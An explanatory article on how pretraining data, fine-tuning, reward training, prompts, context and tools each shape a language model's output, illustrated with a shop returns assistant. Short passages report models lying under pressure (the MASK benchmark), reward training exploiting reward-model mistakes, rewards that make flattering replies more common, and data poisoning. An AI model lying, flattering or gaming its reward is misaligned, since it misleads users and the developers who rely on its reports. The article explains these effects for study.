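# How training data, prompts, context and tools each determine what a language model outputs

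## How a language model system produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on these models. People usually use a model through a harness (some engineers call it a scaffold), which is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and controls when it stops.

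The training data, the rewards, the model's design, the instructions, the documents the model receives and its tools all affect an answer. Engineers can change most of these separately, and each part that can be changed this way is called a layer. An explainer on surprising AI behaviour from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists five such components: data, training goal, neural architecture, the system around the model, and context. The division matters when something needs fixing. If a shop's assistant gives a customer the wrong returns deadline, the shop could have the model retrained or could correct a web page, and perhaps only one of these would help.

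### Where the weights come from

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn input tokens into predictions. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, sets them by running the model over a huge body of text and penalising wrong predictions of the next token. In CSET's example, the model is given "to be or not to". If it confidently predicts "the", the loss, which measures the error, is high. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make "the" less likely there and "be" more likely. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text well but struggles to refuse harmful requests or to work through problems.

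In post-training, developers train the base model further on example responses and on rewards, such as human ratings of its answers. This turns the text predictor into an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, but its later training text was formatted as messages. After training, the weights normally don't change, so every conversation uses the same ones.

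### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "Can I still return headphones I bought 40 days ago?" Typical returns policies in the model's training data allow 30 days, but the shop's own page allows 60. A tool can look up the purchase date in the shop's records.

The customer's question comes last in the model's input and is often the shortest part. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its input. A system message comes first, then the tool definitions, then instructions written for the particular model. Codex then adds a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the developer or user, and a note of the current folder and command shell. The user's message comes last. The shop's harness would assemble its input in much the same way, from a system prompt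 (the developer's standing instructions) that tells the model to follow the shop's own policy, a description of the order-lookup tool, any earlier messages, the returns page and the question.

All of this becomes one string of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each message begins and whose it is. The harness has to use the same markers the model learned in training. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that share a base model but use different markers. Such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the harness leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

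From this string the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws one:

next token drawn from p(token | context; weights)

The context is all the text, as tokens, that the model receives at that step, and the vertical bar means "given". The system appends the new token to the context and runs the computation again. For example, suppose the answer so far reads "You can return them within". Using invented figures, "30" might have a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.05 without the shop's page in the context. With the page there, the same weights might give "60" a probability of 0.95.

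Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole answer with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

p(answer | context; weights) = p(t₁ | context; weights) × p(t₂ | context, t₁; weights) × p(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂; weights) × …

Early tokens can strongly affect the probabilities of later ones. If the first token sampled is "No", every later token continues from a refusal. Any exact wording has a small probability because it is the product of many probabilities below one, so the customer's chance of getting a yes is the total probability of all the wordings that mean yes.

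The cycle runs until the model produces a stop marker. OpenAI's guide to the Harmony format of its gpt-oss models (2025) defines one marker for a finished answer and another for a tool call. The call is only text that gives the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number. When the harness detects the tool-call marker, it stops generation, runs the tool, appends the result as a new message under the tool's name, and restarts the model on the longer string. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) formally defines a tool as a name, a description, a specification of its parameters and an executable function. The function runs outside the model, which receives only the result.

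Suppose the lookup returns 26 October and the system message gives today's date as 5 December. Forty days have passed and the limit on the page is 60, so the assistant should say yes. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it writes a message to the user.

When the customer writes again, the harness sends the model the earlier messages and tool results as text, along with the new question. This text grows with each turn, but every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for input and output combined in one call. When a conversation gets too long, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces the history with a written summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes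 clear only later.

### Two routes to the output

The formula has two inputs, the weights and the context. The function p is the model's design, the rule that turns these inputs into probabilities. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write the formula as a policy π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context. They point out that when the design is fixed, experience can influence a model's behaviour only through θ or c. Training-time layers change the weights, and most run-time layers change the context.

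| Layer | Where it acts | What it supplies in the headphones case |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Weights | Fluent English, and a leaning towards 30 days |
| Post-training | Weights | The habit of answering as an assistant and calling tools in the right format |
| Model design | The function p | The capacity to connect the question with a rule many tokens earlier |
| Sampling settings | The draw | How often a less probable answer comes out |
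| Prompt | Context | The question, and the instruction to follow the shop's own policy |
| Documents, examples and history | Context | The 60-day rule |
| Reasoning trace | Context | The comparison of 40 with 60 |
| Tools | Context | The purchase date |
| Harness | Mostly context | The assembly of all this text, and the running of the lookup |

Some run-time layers affect the output without changing the weights or the context. Sampling settings alter how the system draws from the model's probabilities, a filter can block or rewrite a finished answer, and a router can send the question to another model. The system can also enforce an output format during sampling. OpenAI notes that describing a format in the prompt influences the gpt-oss models but does not guarantee that they follow it, so a developer who needs that guarantee has to use enforcement.

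A model's weights can also change after release. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database, and let it adapt as it worked. Keeping records of past attempts in the context raised its mean success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same attempts, which updated the weights between rounds, brought it to 51.6%.

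Context mattered most there, but the balance varies. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b sort Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges. Changing only the harness raised accuracy to 50.0%, and then updating the weights raised it to 70.1%. The improved harness relied on a conventional statistical text classifier, so part of the first gain probably came from ordinary code rather than the model's context. The order of the changes may also matter, which is one reason dividing credit between layers needs its own methods.

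The two routes are less distinct mathematically than the formula makes them look. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analysed the transformer block, the repeating unit of most current language models, and showed that running the block with context is equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly different values for some of the weights. The distinction still holds for anyone building or repairing a system, because the stored weights never change and the effect disappears when the context is removed.

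### Cases that fall under more than one layer

People use the word "prompt" loosely. Bolin uses it for the model's whole input. Anthropic defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model, and uses "prompt engineering" only for writing instructions. In this narrower sense, the prompt is the part of the context that tells the model what to do.

A worked example inside a prompt is therefore both prompt and context. Suppose the shop's system prompt includes a sample exchange in which a customer asks about a kettle after 50 days and the assistant replies that the limit is 60. The sample shows the model how to answer and also states the 60-day rule. Deleting the sample removes both, so a test that does this can't show which one mattered.

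A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to work through a problem before its final answer. The model outputs the trace one token at a time, and each token becomes context for the ones after it. The harness determines how long the trace stays in context. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI advises developers to pass the trace back in when the model has called a tool partway through its reasoning, and to drop it once the model has given a final answer. If the shop assistant's trace included a line working out that 40 is less than 60, that line would help shape this reply but would no longer be in context when the customer asked the next question.

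Harnesses also add text to the context that no user or developer typed during the conversation, and this text affects the model's output. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces several examples, including a stub that replaces a deleted tool result and states the result's length, and a reminder that the model has called the same tool with the same arguments several times.

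A tool description can change a model's answer even if the model never calls the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) put 500 simple questions to six models, first with no tool and then with a tool listed that was on the same subject but could not help. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in fewer than one trial in twelve. Without a tool, for example, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool listed it replied that it could only provide weather information. Some models' scores hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool listed. Paturi and colleagues asked each question once per condition, so chance could explain a change on any single question, but it could not plausibly explain a fall of almost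 35 points across 3,000 trials.

The wording of the description also affects how often a model calls its tool. In one set of tests in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the model Phi-4 called its tool in 45% of episodes under one description and in 92% under another.

A layer affects an output if changing that layer alone changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. An output here is what the whole system delivers to the user, so a filter can affect it too. A single answer is not enough to show whether a layer has an effect. The same request can get a yes one day and a no the next when nothing has changed, and a new system prompt can double the chance of a wrong answer while leaving a particular answer the same.

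### Accuracy and alignment

Accuracy is how often the output is true or solves the task. Alignment is how far the output follows the intentions and limits that the system's developers and users legitimately set. A customer's instruction to refund somebody else's order, for example, is not legitimate, so the assistant should not follow it. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, defines alignment more briefly as "ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives", which leaves open whose objectives count. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* addresses this with a chain of command, under which the company's models should follow its published specification of their behaviour, together with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

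An answer from the shop's assistant can be accurate or aligned without being both. Suppose the system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal order details before the customer has confirmed an email address. If the assistant immediately replies, "Yes, you bought them on 26 October and we sent them to 14 Mill Lane", the answer may be accurate, but it is misaligned because it breaks the shop's rule. Now suppose the shop cut its returns period to 30 days last week and nobody updated the returns page. If the assistant checks the email address, consults the page as instructed and says the customer can still return the order, it has done what the shop and the customer wanted of it, but its answer is false.

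Measurements on real models show a related gap between what a model can state correctly and what it states under pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about a fact when asked neutrally with their answers under such pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy on the neutral questions rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The paper's terms differ slightly from the ones above, because it scores accuracy on the neutral answer, whereas a lie told to a user is itself an inaccurate output.

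## What a model learns from pretraining data

Stored knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or tools. Most of it comes from pretraining, which scores the model only on how well it predicts text, not on whether the text is true. How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the training text.

### Matching text and telling the truth

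The loss at each position in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a document of n tokens, the total is

loss = −log p(t₁) − log p(t₂ | t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the actual next token, and 4.6 when it assigns 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

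A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose "You can return items within" continues with 30 days on 70% of the pages that contain it, 14 days on 20% and 60 days on 10%. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.80. A more confident model, with 98% on 30 and 1% on each of the others, has an average loss of 1.40, because on three pages in ten it gave the actual continuation a probability of only 1%. In general, the average loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The divergence measures the gap between the text's probabilities and the model's, and is zero only when they match.

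If most pages on a subject state a false belief, the model with the lowest loss will usually repeat it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions, to argue that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. On well-documented subjects, matching the training text mostly produces true statements, because nearly everyone who names the capital of Hungary, for example, correctly writes Budapest.

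### What a model can recall

Training text stops at some date, the knowledge cut-off. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that a model also picks up the errors and outdated information in that text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give a recent example. Argentina held the men's football World Cup from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model with an earlier cut-off will still name Argentina as the holder unless its context supplies the newer result, and sometimes even then. Training text also contains less about events just before the cut-off, since people keep writing about an event for years.

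Models recall common facts from before the cut-off better than rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents that mention its subject. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 newer models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references were real and had the right details, and another model judged their relevance, giving a combined quality score of up to 1. In 37 of the 38 models, the score tended to rise with the number of published works on the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32.

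For 16 of the models, Smith and colleagues fitted a formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula predicts a score of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. It accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores, so training methods and other factors also matter.

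Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network reduces the interference, which would explain why larger models recall more obscure material. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, mostly filled in a template. Only 22 of its 215 references were verifiable, and eight of its nine references on political science were the same book with different years.

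The study is correlational, and the count of published works is only a stand-in for the training data, which the researchers could not inspect. Fouilhé and colleagues used a different stand-in, the general frequency of country names, and got a more mixed result. They did not test plain recall, but put a false capital in the prompt and measured how often 31 models still gave the true one. In 17 models, the true capital was clearly more common in answers about countries with more frequent names, but frequency made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Its developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, which may be enough for it to learn the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, general word frequency may be a poor guide to what was in its training data.

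A model may fail to recall a fact that its weights contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article text leading up to it, and as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it without that text. The frontier models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning trace they failed to recall 26–34%. When they reasoned before answering, they recalled many of these.

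Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Small models failed to store many of the facts, including 85% in the case of Gemma 3 1B. The article text may have helped some models infer an answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out guessable facts. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, so models probably store a smaller share of facts about obscure ones.

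### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which training data states a fact also affects what a model learns. After training on "Alice's husband is Bob", a model may complete that sentence correctly but fail to name Bob's wife. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. For a fact ARB, where R is a relation between A and B, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse as a model's failure to predict A from B under the inverse relation R⁻¹ after training on ARB. Swapping the words in a sentence is not always a fair test, because "Bob is a plumber" does not imply that a plumber is Bob.

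The training objective is a likely explanation. The sentence about Alice trains the model to predict "Bob" after "Alice", but not "Alice" after "Bob". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models could handle the meaning of inverse relations, and that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed the data in another way and raised a small model's success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50%.

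The gap between recalling a fact in its original direction and in reverse is much narrower in frontier models. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5, without a reasoning trace, recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple-choice, which suggests that the weights store the link between the two names but the models often fail to recall it when the question is reversed.

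### Errors that remain when every document is true

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that removing errors from the training data would not be enough to prevent hallucinations, which it defines as plausible falsehoods. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

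Their proof compares writing with sorting. Divide all the plausible texts on a subject into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains no errors. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives each text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

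err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the probability that the model writes an erroneous text, and err_test is the share of test items the rule mislabels. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the rule accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the test gives it a weight of 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_test. If the rule rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can fall on valid texts, so the rest must fall on errors.

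Pretraining tends to keep δ, the model's calibration error, small. If the texts above the threshold had too much probability in total, scaling them all down would reduce the loss, and training would tend to find that improvement. A calibrated model will therefore make errors wherever it can't tell valid texts from false ones. It rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it is more likely to get them wrong.

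To estimate how many errors this causes, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, where knowing one answer does not help with any other. A model can only guess such facts about people who are absent from its training data. The chance that the next example concerns somebody new is roughly the share of examples so far whose subject appears exactly once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. This share is called the singleton rate.

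If a training set contains ten birthday statements, with four about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Carla, Dev and Ewa, then three of the ten statements are singletons and the singleton rate is 0.3. About 30% of further questions from the same source should then concern somebody new. For these people, a calibrated model spreads its probability over 365 dates and is almost always wrong. It would therefore get roughly 30% of all questions wrong even if it had memorised all five birthdays.

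Ten examples are enough to show the idea but far too few for the theorem. For birthdays, with singleton rate sr and N training examples, it gives the following bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If sr is 0.2 and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18% with 100 million. With ten examples, the bound is far below zero and therefore useless. The theorem also applies when the training data includes statements such as "I don't know", so adding them would not fully solve the problem.

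### Objections to the argument

A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept this and argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system matches the training text badly, so its δ is large. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration, so the bound does not set a minimum error rate for a finished assistant.

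Earlier work in computability theory concluded more broadly that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination negligible. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs may still come up very rarely. The singleton bound is compatible with them too, since the singleton rate falls as more of the facts recur in the data. Collecting enough good data is difficult in practice because many facts, such as most people's birthdays, hardly ever appear in print.

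The singleton bound also leaves many real errors unexplained. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, discusses invented book and article references. Publications usually appear in several places, such as journals and personal web pages, so few of them should be singletons, yet models often get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Poor recall may be another cause, since Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models often failed to recall facts they had stored. The bound is a minimum error rate for a calibrated base model, and poor storage and poor recall can raise the actual rate above it.

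*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) also objects that better calibration and more abstention can't correct a model whose internal picture of the world is wrong. Kalai and colleagues' theory does allow for some errors of this sort. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and they attribute this to a poor model for the task, because DeepSeek-V3 reads tokens rather than letters. But the objection is still a good argument against relying on abstention alone, because a model that is confidently wrong won't abstain.

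### Tests that reward guessing

The theorem concerns pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that hallucinations survive later training because of how people score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only a little.

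They also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models, using 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

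According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage guessing. The experiment supports that narrower claim, but it does not show how much developers' pursuit of high scores has added to the errors of current models. The safeguard would also miss some kinds of error, because a model that has learned a popular myth may give the same wrong answer twice.

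### Flawed data and small amounts of data

Errors in the training text can still cause errors in a model's output. The theorem assumes error-free data, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates from models trained on real corpora. Data poisoning experiments, in which researchers deliberately plant false or harmful examples, show that even a small amount of bad data can change what a model outputs.

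A model can learn misleading patterns even from accurate data. CSET describes a medical system that learned to predict disease from chest X-rays partly by recognising hospital watermarks. The images were genuine, but knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis, and the training objective did not distinguish that clue from the patient's anatomy. CSET also describes an image generator that turned horses into zebras and, when a horse had a rider, put stripes on the rider too. More varied pictures would probably have prevented this. Neither system was a language model, but a language model's training objective also favours any pattern that improves prediction.

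The effect of adding a document depends on what the corpus already contains. One more page giving the capital of France will change almost nothing, but a single obituary may be the only source for someone's date of birth. A small set of examples can also matter if it supplies a missing pattern. For example, including facts written in both orders removes most reversal failures.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

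Training-data attribution means trying to find which training documents contributed to an output. The simplest tools index the corpus and search it for long word-for-word runs from the model's answer. If a distinctive passage of fifty words appears in just one document, the model has very probably memorised it from there. A match on a common phrase is much weaker evidence. If the shop's assistant writes "within 30 days of purchase", a search might find thousands of pages with those words but could not show which of them, if any, influenced the answer. Text matching also misses paraphrases and translations. It can make a false answer look well supported, because every phrase in an invented reference may occur somewhere in the corpus even though the whole reference does not.

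Influence functions, a method from statistics, address cause more directly. They estimate how much the probability of an output would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. The usual formula is

influence of d on y ≈ ∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

Here d is the training document and y is the output. Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how a small change in each weight would alter the log-probability, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. The influence is large and positive when the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the output more probable, so the method can find a document that shares no wording with the output.

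For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes a small change near the end point of training, so it may poorly predict the effect of removing a large body of text. If ten thousand pages repeat the same 30-day limit, each one may have almost no influence, although the model would probably answer differently if all of them were missing. The most direct check is to retrain the model without the documents and compare the outputs, but this is rarely affordable for a large model.

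Both methods need access to the training corpus, which many developers do not release. Neither can show that an answer is true, since an influential document may be wrong. An answer may also depend little on any particular training document. If the shop's assistant gives the 60-day limit because the returns page is in its context, a search of the pretraining data will not find the source.

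## How fine-tuning and rewards shape responses

Post-training changes some of the probabilities that pretraining produced. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps for the models in ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

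### Learning from examples and from scores

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, usually counted only on the tokens of the response. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to ask for an email address before it discusses an order, and a base model would open that way once in a million replies. In an example reply, that opening has a loss of 13.8, so training on it raises its probability sharply, even though the model would almost never have written it. Reinforcement learning is much less likely to teach the same opening, because it scores only responses that the model writes itself.

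The scores can come from human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they will choose. The usual reward model gives each response a number r, such that

p(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple version in which a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as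 a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

### How a reward changes probabilities

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty keeps the model's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

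At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another would gain exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. That means r(y) − β log(new p(y) / old p(y)) has the same value for every response y. Rearranging gives the optimum, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full:

new p(y) = old p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

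Z is the sum of old p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the shop's assistant opens 1% of its replies with "Good news!", and the reward model gives those replies a score of 1 and all others 0. With β at 0.25, the factor exp(1/0.25) is 54.6, so the new probability is 0.01 × 54.6 / (0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99), or about 36%. Raising it to 100% would increase the average reward, but the larger penalty would outweigh the gain. The objective is 0.01 for the unchanged model, 0.11 at 36% and −0.15 at 100%.

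| Old probability | New, β = 1 | New, β = 0.25 | New, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 2.2% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A response that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies the starting probability. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the starting model could already produce.

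Actual training only approximates this optimum, and some training methods drop the penalty. Others periodically replace the starting model in the formula with the latest version. If "Good news!" had reached 36% before such a replacement, a second round with the same reward and β could raise it to 97%.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Under a literal reading of the formula, reinforcement learning can't produce a response that had zero probability before training. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this limit hardly ever applies exactly, because a language model gives every permitted token some probability above zero. In practice, the obstacle is that successful responses can be too rare to turn up during training. If the model solves a problem with probability s, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a problem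 it solves once in a million attempts, 16 attempts give a chance of 0.0016%. Those attempts will almost certainly all fail, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that training then has no successful reasoning to reinforce.

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them use existing abilities more reliably. Many tests use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but the original model catches up when both have hundreds of attempts, the original model could already find those solutions.

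Wu and colleagues found this pattern in several models. On a hard graph-colouring task, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the models with and without this training both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts at each. They also gave ProRL-1.5B-v2 and the model it was trained from between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved.

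Supervised fine-tuning on examples did more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of problems a model could solve. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset with each method. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (41% against 36%), but supervised fine-tuning did better with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). This fits how the methods differ, since an example can supply a solution that the model would hardly ever find by sampling.

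In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens responsible for the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain.

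Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. The later substitutions mattered more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing "Wait" into the base model's solutions at fixed kinds of places cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Making the base model favour its own most probable responses did not help consistently either. So the base model could do most of the reasoning, but at a few points it could not reliably choose how to continue. Whether learning to make those choices counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

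Other experiments found clearer evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the training data at every stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128, the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts, by up to 42% on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. It brought no improvement when pretraining already covered the tasks or when the tasks were far too hard.

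*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. This is plausible because the success rates of the individual steps multiply. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 90% raises the rate for the whole problem to 59%, without adding any new steps.

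Sub-skills do not always combine so easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed problems that needed both, and accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning examples had included some two-part problems. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part alone.

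These results are more compatible than the two camps' slogans suggest. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it can also teach the model to solve new problems when the training tasks are just beyond that range. The pass@k comparisons above used models with at most 14 billion weights, so they don't show how much the largest models can gain from much longer training.

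### Rewards with unintended effects

Training with the reward formula makes any feature that scores well more common, including features nobody meant to reward. Developers usually add up several reward signals, so a new signal can change which of two styles of answer scores higher. Suppose the existing signals score a frank reply 0.3 above a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. The flattering reply now leads by 0.2. With β at 0.25, training on the original signals multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.3, while training with the new signal included multiplies them by 2.2.

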